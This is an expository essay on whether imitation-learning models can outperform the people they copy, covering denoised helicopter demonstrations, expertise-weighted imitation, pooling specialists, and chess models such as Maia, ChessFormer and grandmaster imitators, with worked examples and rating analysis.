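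In 2008, Adam Coates, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used an expert pilot's demonstrations to teach a radio-controlled helicopter aerobatics. The pilot flew each maneuver several times, never perfectly. The researchers treated every flight as a noisy version of one path that he was trying to follow. Because his timing varied between attempts, they had to line the flights up in time before estimating that path. They reported that the helicopter then flew the maneuvers better than the pilot had demonstrated them.

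This is a good example of denoising, but not of imitation alone. The helicopter's controller used a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls to stay as close as possible to the estimated path, rather than copying the pilot's stick movements. The demonstrations supplied that path, but part of the improvement came from the engineering used to follow it.

### Errors that demonstrators share

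Guan and colleagues conclude that a network can beat its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random". If their corrupted labels had mostly turned fours into nines, the network would have learned to classify fours as nines, and more training images would have made it more confident in that mistake.

Goldberg's data suggest how large the shared part of professionals' mistakes can be. Averaging the 29 psychologists raised R_s, the measure of consistency, from 0.77 to 0.89, but raised G, which measures how well they weighed the scores, only from 0.68 to 0.72. The psychologists had some of the same wrong ideas about what the scores meant, and averaging did not remove them. A simple formula that combined five of the scores, without any psychologist's judgment, reached 0.44, compared with 0.35 for all 29 psychologists together. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's earlier warning that a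 model of judges with "common misconceptions" will also weigh the information badly.

Majority voting can make a shared error more frequent. If 70% of players fall for the same trap in a chess position, an exact imitator falls for it 70% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move falls for it every time.

It is hard to design a way around this without some outside information about what is correct. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method that estimates how skilled each demonstrator is from the recorded actions alone. They assume that a demonstrator with expertise ρ, a number between 0 and 1, chooses each of the available actions with probability

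ρ × (probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ)/(number of actions)

A demonstrator with expertise ρ = 0.6 choosing among four moves, one of which is best, would play the best move 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Training estimates the best policy and each demonstrator's expertise together. Beliaev and colleagues report that the resulting policy can outperform even the best demonstrator, and that it beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess endgames.

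The formula treats everything that is not random as skill. If most demonstrators prefer the same bad move, the method will tend to count it as the best one and rate the people who avoid it as less expert. Beliaev and colleagues also point out that, even when their assumptions hold, the same recorded actions can come from skilled people following one policy or from less skilled people following a more decisive one. They show that the data can be used to distinguish these cases under certain conditions, but one of those conditions is that mistakes are random.

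A better model of the demonstrators doesn't help with shared errors either. The training loss doesn't depend on results, so learning a mistake that people make regularly lowers it as much as learning a good move. A more capable model can also learn errors that a simple one would average out. Goldberg's formulas could not represent a psychologist's mistaken reaction to a particular combination of scores, but a large network trained on enough of that psychologist's ratings could learn the mistake and would repeat it. In the limiting case of the lens model equation, where R_s reaches 1, the model predicts the judge's ratings perfectly and is exactly as accurate as the judge.

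## Combining demonstrators with different strengths

Averaging demonstrators' answers helps when people usually get a question right and occasionally slip, but it helps much less when most of them can't answer the question. An imitator might also learn chemistry from a chemist and law from a lawyer. It could then outperform each of them across the two subjects combined, even if neither ever made a careless mistake. This requires only one reliable demonstrator for each kind of question, as long as the imitator follows that person on those questions.

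### Three specialists and a quiz

Zhang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that combining demonstrators can work in an extreme case. They divide all situations into k groups. Demonstrator i acts perfectly in group i and picks actions at random everywhere else. If the test includes situations from at least two groups, an imitator trained on their pooled data beats every demonstrator once its sampling temperature is low enough.

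Suppose a chemist, a historian and a lawyer take a multiple-choice quiz with four options per question, and a third of the questions cover each subject. Each person answers every question in their own subject correctly and guesses on the rest, for an average score of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4, or 50%.

An exact imitator learns from all three equally. On a chemistry question, the chemist always picks the right option and the other two each pick it a quarter of the time, so the imitator's probabilities are

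right option: (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2

each wrong option: (0 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/6

The same holds for history and law. At a temperature of 1, the imitator scores 50%, the same as the people it copies. But the right option is three times as likely as any other on every question, so lowering the temperature raises the score to 75% at 0.5 and 90% at 1/3. Greedy play gets every question right.

Pooling produces this gain because on each question the non-specialists' guesses spread evenly over the options, so the specialist's answer stands out. Removing the noise from one person's answers would not produce it. A model trained only on the chemist would give each of the four options a probability of 25% on every history question, and because lowering the temperature can't break a tie, it would score 50% overall at any temperature.

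The right option's lead is 1/k, where k is the number of specialists, so it shrinks as specialists are added. With 100 specialists and four options, the right option has a probability of 25.75% and each of the others 24.75%. The proof assumes unlimited data, so any lead is enough. With limited data, it would take about 45,000 answers to the same question to put the right option three standard deviations ahead of a given wrong one.

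The proof also depends on non-specialists guessing evenly. Suppose there are ten specialists, and the nine who don't know a subject each pick one tempting wrong option with probability p and otherwise choose evenly among the other three. On average, the tempting option gets 9p votes and the right one gets 1 + 3(1 − p). The tempting option therefore gets more votes on average if p is above 1/3, which is not far above the 25% from even guessing. With only three specialists, p would have to exceed 62.5%.

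Zhang and colleagues also simulated a case in which nobody guesses. Five demonstrators each used a differently distorted version of the correct rule to sort random data points into ten classes. The researchers trained a simple model on 10,000 points, each labeled by one demonstrator chosen at random. The model beat the best demonstrator when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Consistent errors can therefore cancel too if they differ from person to person, which the researchers ensured by drawing each distortion independently.

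### Estimating who is good at what

The imitator in the quiz gives everyone equal weight and relies on the wrong answers to cancel. Another approach is to work out who is reliable in which situations, as in chess systems that choose which imitated grandmaster to follow in each position. Beliaev and colleagues, whose method treats each demonstrator as a blend of the best policy and random actions, also let the blend vary with the situation. They calculate it as

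expertise of demonstrator i in situation s = σ(f_1(s) × w_i1 + f_2(s) × w_i2 + …)

Here f_1(s) is how much the first skill matters in situation s, and w_i1 is how good demonstrator i is at that skill. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets all the f and w values, so nobody has to define the skills.

Training fits the demonstrators' skills, the importance of each skill in each situation, and one policy that all the demonstrators share. The loss is again the negative log probability of the recorded action, but this probability now depends on who acted, so the data must identify the demonstrator. The data don't need to include ratings of anyone's skill. After training, the developer keeps the shared policy and can discard the rest.

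Beliaev and colleagues illustrate this with two demonstrators and three possible actions. In one situation, the best policy and Demonstrator 1 both take the first action 80% of the time. Demonstrator 2 has a skill of −1.79 there, which gives an expertise of 0.14, so he takes the first action with probability 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86/3, or 40%. In another situation, their roles are reversed. Behavior cloning would average the two demonstrators and take the best action 60% of the time in both situations. The new method recovers the best policy's 80%, because a model with one good policy and two unevenly skilled people predicts the data better than a single average policy.

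The method beat the competing ones in 21 of 23 settings, improving reward by 7% on average and by up to 60%. These figures compare learning methods with each other, so they don't show whether the learned policy beat the demonstrators. Beliaev and colleagues tested that separately in four simple grid games, using ten simulated demonstrators with different amounts of random noise. In 100 trials of each game, the policy beat the best demonstrator every time in one game, 95 times in another, 29 times in a third and never in the fourth.

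In most of these experiments, the method assigned each demonstrator a single level of expertise, because letting it vary with the situation didn't improve the results. Most of the reported gains therefore come from giving better demonstrators more weight. Only one experiment tested whether the method could combine different strengths. It used a sequence of three rooms, each requiring a different skill, and three simulated demonstrators who were each expert in one room. In the other two rooms, they acted competently some of the time and at random the rest. The table shows average rewards, where 1 is the maximum.

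| Competent actions outside own room | Best demonstrator | Behavior cloning | One expertise level per person | Expertise varies by situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When the demonstrators were nearly helpless outside their own rooms, the full method did far better than the best of them, while plain copying did much worse. When they acted competently half the time, the best demonstrator outscored the full method, 0.90 to 0.86. The test favored the method because the simulated demonstrators made exactly the kind of random errors it assumes.

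Results with human chess players were weaker. The method ranked five groups of Lichess players in the correct order of strength from their king-and-pawn endings, without using their ratings. But the policy it learned lost the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move, compared with 4.0 for behavior cloning.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, dropped the assumption that errors are random. They assumed that every demonstrator takes some actions from a good policy and the rest from a bad one, in different proportions. They trained a model to guess which demonstrator took each action. Better demonstrators take good actions more often, so the researchers could use these guesses to sort the actions into two groups. The sorting doesn't show which group is the good one, so the method still needs a little outside information about what is correct. Pan and colleagues had an expert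 check five actions, and found that checking one worked about as well.

Pan and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots, with bad actions from a policy at an early stage of training, whose mistakes had a pattern. When the demonstrators' share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the method earned at least twice the reward of every competitor that learned from the same unsorted data. In that test, the method of Beliaev and colleagues did worse than behavior cloning on two of the robots and somewhat better on the other two. When every demonstrator was poor, with 5% to 15% good actions, the new method still beat all these competitors on every robot, though on one its reward was only about 1.8 times the next best. These results are limited as evidence about imitation because, after sorting the actions, Pan and colleagues trained their policy by reinforcement learning in the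 simulator, with the estimated quality of each action as the reward. The demonstrators also all drew on the same two policies, so none of them was a specialist.

### Writers who stick to what they know

A language model may benefit from specialists' knowledge without estimating anyone's expertise. Cunningham argues that people mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. He expects the same from an image model that learns to spot tumors from children's scans labeled by a pediatric radiologist and animal scans labeled by a veterinary radiologist. The model could outperform either radiologist on the two sets of scans combined.

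Suppose the chemist, historian and lawyer in the quiz each supply 90% of the recorded answers in their own subject. An exact imitator would then answer correctly with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4, or 92.5%, without any change in temperature. Each person would still score 50% on the whole quiz.

Cunningham also considers what happens when people write outside their expertise. Suppose a hydrologist and an entomologist are asked the same two numerical questions, one from each field. The correct answer to both is 10, and anyone who doesn't know guesses 0. If they write down only what they know, a model trained on their answers gets both right. If both answer everything, a model that learns the average outputs 5 for each question. Its squared error is 25 on each, while each person's is 0 in their own field and 100 in the other. The model is still better than either person overall, since each person's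 error averages 50, but it is worse than the specialist in each field.

The outcome is worse when the least informed people write the most. Cunningham's examples are astrology, conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as facts. Most people who write about Virgos believe in astrology, so this was a good prediction of what they write.

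The wording of a question also affects which writers a model imitates. Cunningham quotes a blogger's observation that more intelligent questions get more intelligent answers from ChatGPT, just as questions in Spanish get answers in Spanish. He suspects that instruction tuning, although it improves most test scores, can make a model use less of the specialist knowledge in its original training text, because the paid writers it imitates are usually not experts. These explanations are plausible, but Cunningham only illustrates them and doesn't measure how much of a language model's ability comes from specialization.

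### Beating every specialist overall

On each quiz question, the greedy imitator gives the same answer as the specialist in that subject. It outscores each of the three people over the whole quiz, which is superhuman in Cunningham's strong sense, but it only matches the best person's answer on each question. Combining their strengths can't produce an answer that none of them could give.

A language model can learn from specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match the probabilities that one or more teacher models give to each next word. The student receives no reward for correct answers, though the teachers may have learned from rewards. In *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026), one student learned from four specialists and averaged 16.7 on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 16.4 for the strongest teacher. Using the best teacher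 for each benchmark would have raised the average to 17.7, so the student achieved only about a quarter of that gain. Some specialists still outscored it on their best benchmarks.

A teacher that is strong in a subject may still be a poor guide at a particular point in an answer. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) therefore weights the teachers separately at each step, without using a label for the question's subject. A teacher gets more weight where its predictions differ from a reference model's more than they usually do.

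*Latent-MOPD* (2026) reports that a student trained on three specialists of its own size did more than match each one in its own field. On five of nine benchmarks in logic, programming and mathematics, it beat the best teacher for that benchmark. But the best teacher on a benchmark gets some questions wrong that another teacher gets right, so a student can beat it by combining their skills, without answering any one question better than all of its teachers.

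## Chess models trained on weak players, and low-temperature sampling

Some chess programs have learned only from weak players' games and then outplayed those players by hundreds of rating points. The gain depends on how the program picks its moves. If it always plays the move its demonstrators would most likely have played, it follows something like their majority vote, and ratings can be used to measure how much stronger that makes it than the individual players.

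### Maia

In 2020, researchers from the University of Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft released Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. They trained each network on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999 (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). They left out very fast games and positions where a player had under 30 seconds left, because people short of time may move at random.

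The researchers based Maia on the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero examines possible continuations before it moves, but the researchers dropped this search because it made Maia worse at predicting people's moves. Maia gives every legal move a probability and plays the most probable one. Each network also learned to predict who would win but doesn't use that prediction to choose moves.

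At its best, Maia predicted the human move about 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the best of the ordinary chess engines in the same test. Most of the networks were better at predicting players one or two rating bands above their own than at predicting the players they had learned from. They also played better than the players they had learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues likened playing Maia 1100, the network for the lowest band, to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

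Anyone can play against three of the networks on Lichess, which rates them the same way it rates people. The table shows their ratings in 2024. Rapid games give each player roughly ten minutes, and blitz games about five.

| Network | Its demonstrators' ratings | Rapid rating | Blitz rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1510 | 1459 |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1662 | |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1782 | 1611 |

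In rapid games, Lichess rated Maia 1100 more than 300 points above the strongest player it could have learned from. By the Elo formula, it should score about 86 points in 100 games against that player. Other estimates are similar. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports a blitz rating of 1487, and *ChessArena* (2025) estimates a rating of about 1600, roughly the level of an average player.

The advantage shrinks as the demonstrators get stronger. According to Lichess, Maia 1500 was about 60 points above the top of its band, while Maia 1900 was more than 100 points below the bottom of its band on the rapid scale and nearly 300 below on the blitz scale. These figures conflict with Anderson and colleagues' original announcement that every Maia plays above the band it learned from.

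Part of the conflict may come from changes in the ratings. In a Lichess forum post, *why is there rating deflation on lichess*, a user pointed out that all three bots had lost more than 100 points in three years and suspected that ratings had fallen across the site. If so, the 2024 figures understate the bots' strength relative to the players of 2016 to 2019, whose games Maia learned from. Adding 100 points to Maia 1900's rapid rating would bring it close to its band, but not above it. The bots may also have lost points because their opponents learned how to beat them. According to the Maia Chess code page, the networks play the same move every time in a given position, so the bots on Lichess rely on an opening book for variety. Under either explanation, Maia 1100's lead would be larger.

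The Maias also differ from each other much less than their demonstrators do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, jk_182 ran three of the networks on 20,552 Lichess puzzles, which ask the solver to find a specific strong sequence of moves. Counting only complete solutions, Maia 1100 performed at a rating of 1336, Maia 1500 at 1362 and Maia 1900 at 1363, a range of 27 points for networks whose demonstrators were 800 points apart. Puzzle ratings come from a separate pool from game ratings, but they can be compared with each other.

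The blogger had hoped to grade a mistake by finding the weakest Maia that would avoid it. This didn't work, because the networks usually agreed, and sometimes a lower-rated one found the right move when the higher-rated ones missed it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) found the same inconsistency on a larger scale. The probability the nine networks assigned to the correct move rose steadily from the lowest rating band to the highest in only 1% of randomly sampled positions. The difference between two Maias in a single position may therefore be largely an accident of training.

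### The blunders that remain

A model that always plays the move it thinks most likely will repeat any mistake that most of the players it copies would make. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than 25% of the time. Since Maia plays the move it predicts, it would have made the same blunder in those positions. In the other cases, fewer than three quarters of the total, it would have played a different move, so it can do better there than the people it copies.

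CSSLab, the Toronto research group behind Maia, was surprised that the networks could learn a style of play for each rating. People's moves could have been a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often, and then nobody could have predicted which blunder a player would make. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a tempting but wrong pawn move to b6. The Maia networks predict that people stop playing it at a rating of about 1500, and that below that rating it is the most common choice.

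McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained separate networks to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Given only the position, one network was right 67.7% of the time about whether the player would blunder, compared with 50% for guessing. For positions that had come up more than ten times, another network predicted whether over 10% of the players who faced them had blundered, with 76.9% accuracy. So some positions reliably cause trouble for many people. The test doesn't show whether those people all chose the same bad move, which would matter a great deal for a majority vote.

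### Three models with a cap on their demonstrators' ratings

Maia always plays the most likely move, so its ratings combine the effect of copying people with the effect of low-temperature sampling, and the two can't be separated. Zhang and colleagues cite Maia 1100's rating of about 1500 as the main inspiration for their study, in which they trained new chess models and varied the temperature.

Their models, called ChessFormers, are transformers, the type of network used for language models. Each has 50 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers started with about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained each model only on games by players rated at or below a cap. The cap was 1000 for ChessFormer 1000, and higher for ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, which are also named for their caps.

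Zhang and colleagues gave the models each game as a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", with the result at the end, and trained them to predict the next character. The text didn't include board positions, the rules of chess or the players' ratings, so the models had to infer from it where the pieces stood and which moves were legal.

The researchers rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, at three of its weaker settings. To rate those settings, they first had them play several hundred games against the Maia bots on Lichess, which gave ratings of about 1552 for level 1, 1842 for level 3 and 2142 for level 5. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

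At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy play, ChessFormer 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 and ChessFormer 1300 about 1500. ChessFormer 1000 was thus about 450 points above the best player in its training data, and by the Elo formula it should score about 93 points in a hundred games against that player. ChessFormer 1300 would score about 76 against the best player in its own training data. ChessFormer 1500 only reached about the level of the players it was trained on.

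The models beat their demonstrators only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 predicts for exact imitators.

Illegal moves may explain part of Zhang and colleagues' results. At a temperature of 1, a model occasionally samples an unlikely character that makes its move illegal or unreadable. A temperature of 0.001 almost eliminates these random errors, but a model whose most likely move is illegal will make nearly the same attempt five times and lose. The rating therefore depends on both the quality of the model's moves and its ability to write them correctly.

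### What low temperature guarantees

According to Proposition 2 in the same paper, greedy play beats the best demonstrator if and only if there is some temperature τ between 0 and 1 such that sampling at every temperature from 0 to τ also beats the best demonstrator.

The proof starts from the fact that, as the temperature approaches 0, the model's probabilities approach those of greedy play, so its average reward approaches that of greedy play. If greedy play earns 0.60 and the best demonstrator earns 0.55, the model's reward must stay above 0.55 once the temperature is low enough. The converse holds because the range of temperatures includes 0, which is greedy play.

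Proposition 2 shows only that if a developer knows greedy play is better than the best demonstrator, they can expect the same of play at temperatures close to 0. It doesn't establish that greedy play is good.

Proposition 3 covers a case where the most common move is always the best one. Suppose a single demonstrator plays a random move with probability ε and the best move the rest of the time, as in the error model of Beliaev and colleagues. The best move is then the most likely one for any ε below 1, so an imitator with unlimited data would play perfect chess if it always chose the most likely move. For example, a demonstrator who moved at random nine times out of ten, in a position with 30 legal moves, would choose the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time.

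No ChessFormer came near that. At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 played Stockfish's first choice about 30% of the time. The model had limited data, but the size of the gap also suggests that weak players' mistakes are far from random.

The temperature formula that Zhang and colleagues give in their theory differs from the usual one. It applies the exponential function directly to the probabilities:

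new p_i = e^(p_i/τ) / [e^(p_1/τ) + e^(p_2/τ) + …]

For three moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this formula gives 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26 at a temperature of 1, while the usual formula leaves them unchanged. Both approach greedy play as the temperature goes to 0, which is all Proposition 2 requires, so its proof holds under either definition. In their experiments, the researchers follow the usual convention and treat a temperature of 1 as the model's original distribution.

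Low-temperature sampling also resembles a majority vote less closely in the ChessFormers than the proofs assume. The models produce one character at a time, so at a low temperature they choose the most likely next character, which may not belong to the most likely move. Suppose a model gives 45% to the pawn move e4, 30% to the knight move Nf3 and 25% to the knight move Nc3. The letter N then has a probability of 55%, so the model writes N and goes on to play Nf3, although e4 is the most likely move. Low temperature still favors common moves in this setup.

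### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether lower temperature improves most moves a little or a few moves a lot. They defined the "favor" of a new way of playing over an old one, in a given position, as

favor = average reward of the new player's move − average reward of the old player's move

The positions come from the new player's games, and the reward is Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after the move. The researchers had ChessFormer 1000, at a temperature of 0.001, play 100 games against Stockfish level 1. The games averaged 38.2 moves. In each position, they also drew 100 moves from the same model at a temperature of 1 to see what it would otherwise have played.

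| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move. The change made little difference in most positions but added more than 5 points in a few, which fits the common experience that weak players lose games through a few serious mistakes. The share of moves outside Stockfish's top five fell from 43.7% to 33.1%, while the share matching its first choice rose by 7 points. The model improved largely by making fewer poor moves, and it still often missed the best one.

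The researchers took the idea for this measure from the performance difference lemma, a theorem in reinforcement learning. Under the lemma, the difference between two players' overall results is the sum of the new player's gains at each position it reaches, with each gain calculated as if the old player played the rest of the game. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning doesn't assume that a weak model plays the rest of the game, so multiplying the 2.15 points by 38 moves doesn't give the gain per game. The figure still shows the direction of the effect and where in the game it arises.

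In one position that Zhang and colleagues examined, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move except rook to e4 loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model converges on that move, because people who miss it can go wrong in many ways and no single mistake is more common than the right move.

### Scattered mistakes and common traps

Suppose chess had only two kinds of position, and every demonstrator played them with the same probabilities. In a scattered position, a demonstrator finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. In a trap position, a demonstrator makes the same tempting mistake 70% of the time and finds the best move the other 30%. The best move earns 1 point and any mistake earns 0.

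An imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 earns 0.4 on average in scattered positions and 0.3 in trap positions, exactly like its demonstrators. Greedy play earns 1 in scattered positions, where the best move has 40% against 10% for each mistake. In trap positions it earns 0, because the mistake always wins the vote. If q is the share of positions that are scattered, then

greedy play: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

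temperature 1: q × 0.4 + (1 − q) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.1q

Greedy play does better when q > 0.3 + 0.1q, that is, when q > 1/3. The table compares three shares and includes a temperature of 0.5.

| Share of scattered positions | Temperature 1 (same as the demonstrators) | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

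When there are few scattered positions, lowering the temperature makes the imitator play worse than the people it copies, and lowering it further widens the gap. A moderate temperature limits both the gain and the loss.

The break-even point also depends on how many points each kind of mistake loses. Greedy play gains 0.6 points in each scattered position and loses 0.3 in each trap position. If a mistake in a trap position lost twice as many points as one in a scattered position, the gain and the loss would be equal, and greedy play would gain points overall only if more than half of the positions were scattered.

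The ratings of Maia 1100, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 suggest that scattered mistakes hurt weak players much more than traps do. Traps also exist, since Maia predicts over a quarter of the worst blunders exactly. A model trained on players who make far fewer scattered mistakes would gain less from greedy play, and traps would account for more of its remaining mistakes.

### Why ChessFormer 1500 didn't beat its players

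Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of ChessFormer 1500 in a similar way. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In their view, the model failed because its training games contained too little variety.

To test this, they measured how much people's moves varied in the same position, using normalized entropy. This is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. In the example above, with 32 legal moves, a scattered position has a normalized entropy of 0.50 and a trap position 0.18. As the researchers expected, average entropy was highest for players rated up to 1000, lower for those up to 1300 and lowest for those up to 1500.

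The evidence is narrow, however, because the researchers could calculate entropy only for positions with more than 100 recorded moves in a sample of a million games. That left about 2,700 to 3,200 positions per dataset, drawn from openings, early middlegames and endgames, so the measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where many games are decided.

Entropy also doesn't distinguish between good and bad moves. If 70% of players find the best move and 30% make the same mistake, the entropy is 0.18, the same as in a trap position, but greedy play would always find the best move in the first case. In openings, much of the variety comes from taste, since several first moves are about equally good. Lower entropy among stronger players could mean that more of them find the right move, or that they prefer the same openings. Neither would show that their mistakes are less scattered.

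In a later experiment, some of the same researchers controlled the variety directly. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of them and had random false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text these experts produced. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy sampling. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The gain depended on having enough experts, because with only a few, the same false answer can come up often enough to compete with the true one.

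This is strong support for the theory when mistakes are independent, though Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

Another possible and simpler explanation for ChessFormer 1500 is a limit shared by all three models, such as difficulty keeping track of a board that isn't shown to them. All three ended up at roughly 1450 to 1500, whatever the cap on their players, and a retest in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) found only small gains as the cap rose. A shared limit would produce the same pattern. The entropy measurements can't rule this out, and with only three models, any trend in the right direction will seem to fit.

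### How much the ratings can bear

The ChessFormers' ratings are indirect. The Maia bots got their ratings by playing people on Lichess, Stockfish's levels got theirs by playing the Maia bots, and the ChessFormers got theirs by playing Stockfish's levels. No ChessFormer played a person or one of its own demonstrators in the experiment. A weakened engine makes different mistakes from a human, so a model might do somewhat better or worse against people than its rating suggests.

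Most of the information about the model's strength also comes from a single opponent, Stockfish level 1. By the Elo formula, a model rated 1450 should score about 36 points in 100 games against level 1, about 9 or 10 against level 3 and about 2 against level 5. The games against level 5 therefore show little except that the model is far weaker. The result relies heavily on level 1's rating of 1552, which has a margin of error of about 45 points. The Maia bots' ratings have declined slowly, so the decline probably moved the scale by only a few dozen points between the 2023 training games and the tests.

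An error of 100 points in either direction would leave ChessFormer 1000 at least 350 points above its best demonstrator. The same error could halve ChessFormer 1300's lead, or put ChessFormer 1500 modestly above its best demonstrator. The claim that ChessFormer 1500 gained nothing is therefore less certain than the claim that ChessFormer 1000 gained a lot.

Another limit is that the players the models surpassed were weak. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave the average rating on Lichess as 1525 in 2020, with only 5% of players below 1000. ChessFormer 1000 therefore learned from roughly the weakest twentieth of players and reached nearly average strength. That is a large improvement, but about half the people on the site are still stronger than the model.

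The theory also leaves some of the improvement unexplained, because it doesn't cover positions that no demonstrator reached. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's internal representations grouped positions by which side was winning, which they take as a sign that it can apply what it learned to new positions. This makes the idea of a vote more plausible in the middlegame. It also means that generalization may account for part of the gain, and the experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of averaging out mistakes.

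Zhang and colleagues write that denoising offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise, and that they found no sign of new abstract reasoning. Their chess models couldn't have provided such evidence, since a model rated 1500 plays moves that many stronger human players would find and often improve on.

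## Why imitators of strong players fall short

Models trained to copy weak players became much stronger than those players, but this advantage shrank when the players being copied were stronger. Maia 1100 and ChessFormer 1000 ended up hundreds of rating points above the people they copied, while ChessFormer 1500 only matched them and Maia 1900 fell below. The grandmaster models whose strength researchers have measured play like ordinary amateurs, though they would beat every human player if the large gains had extended to the top level.

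### Copies of ten grandmasters

For *Mixture of Masters*, researchers at the University of Bologna took ten copies of a chess language model and trained each one further on the games of a different grandmaster, counting only that player's moves in the loss. The ten players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, had an average rating of 2,816 in these games. Adam Karvonen had trained the original model on Lichess games with no cap on the players' ratings. Like the ChessFormers, it has 50 million parameters and learns from the text of games.

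In games kept out of training, each tuned model predicted its own grandmaster's move 45% to 50% of the time. Tuning raised the average match rate only slightly, from 46.3% to 48.3%.

The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting, which Stockfish's developers rate at about 1,320. The table's scores count a win as 100% and a draw as 50%.

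| Grandmaster copied | Games collected | Average rating | Model's score against level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vachier-Lagrave | 1,220 | 2,821 | 57.8% |
| Anand | 4,475 | 2,752 | 59.4% |
| Firouzja | 5,114 | 2,792 | 59.1% |
| Aronian | 6,452 | 2,794 | 59.9% |
| Caruana | 6,658 | 2,799 | 62.5% |
| Giri | 6,886 | 2,746 | 63.7% |
| Carlsen | 8,466 | 2,940 | 62.6% |
| Nakamura | 10,016 | 2,902 | 63.5% |
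| So | 11,764 | 2,819 | 65.6% |
| Nepomniachtchi | 13,238 | 2,792 | 65.3% |

By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to ratings between about 1,375 and 1,430, nearly 1,400 points below the players the models copied. A player rated 2,816 should drop about one point in 5,000 games against the same opponent.

The researchers then combined the five best models into one. A small added network selects which two of the five to use at each layer, based on the position. The next table shows the ratings of the successive versions, converted from their scores in the same way.

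| Model | Score against level 0 | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.1% | 1,349 |
| Average of the ten tuned models | 61.9% | 1,405 |
| Best tuned model | 65.6% | 1,432 |
| Combined model | 69.1% | 1,460 |
| Combined model, legal moves only | 78.7% | 1,547 |

The best single model scored 11.5 points more than the starting model, and the combined model scored 15 points more. Choosing between players helped a little. The combined model beat a plain average of the five models' parameters by up to 3 points, and it also beat versions whose parts had learned from random selections of games. Specialists with different strengths should provide this kind of gain.

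Illegal moves lowered the scores more. The models could not retry after an illegal move, and when the researchers restricted the five best models to legal moves, their scores rose by 11 to 15 points, or about 110 rating points on average. The combined model had also gone through a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded legal moves, but this barely changed its score. The researchers did not reward strong moves because that would have pushed all ten models toward the same style. Even when restricted to legal moves, the combined model remained more than 1,250 rating points below the grandmasters.

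ChessFormer 1000, which learned from players rated 1000 or less, reached about 1450 on the Lichess scale. Stockfish's developers rate level 1 at 1,468, while Zhang and colleagues rate it at 1,552 on Lichess, so the two scales differ. After adjusting for this, a model that imitates grandmasters is about as strong as one that imitates beginners. The Bologna researchers found small differences when they retested the three ChessFormers. Both results suggest that the limit lies more in the models than in the players they learned from.

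However, the grandmaster models had little training. Each trained for 6,000 steps of eight games, and 5,000 steps reportedly took about 25 minutes on one graphics card. These results don't rule out that a larger model, trained for much longer on every available master game, would play far better.

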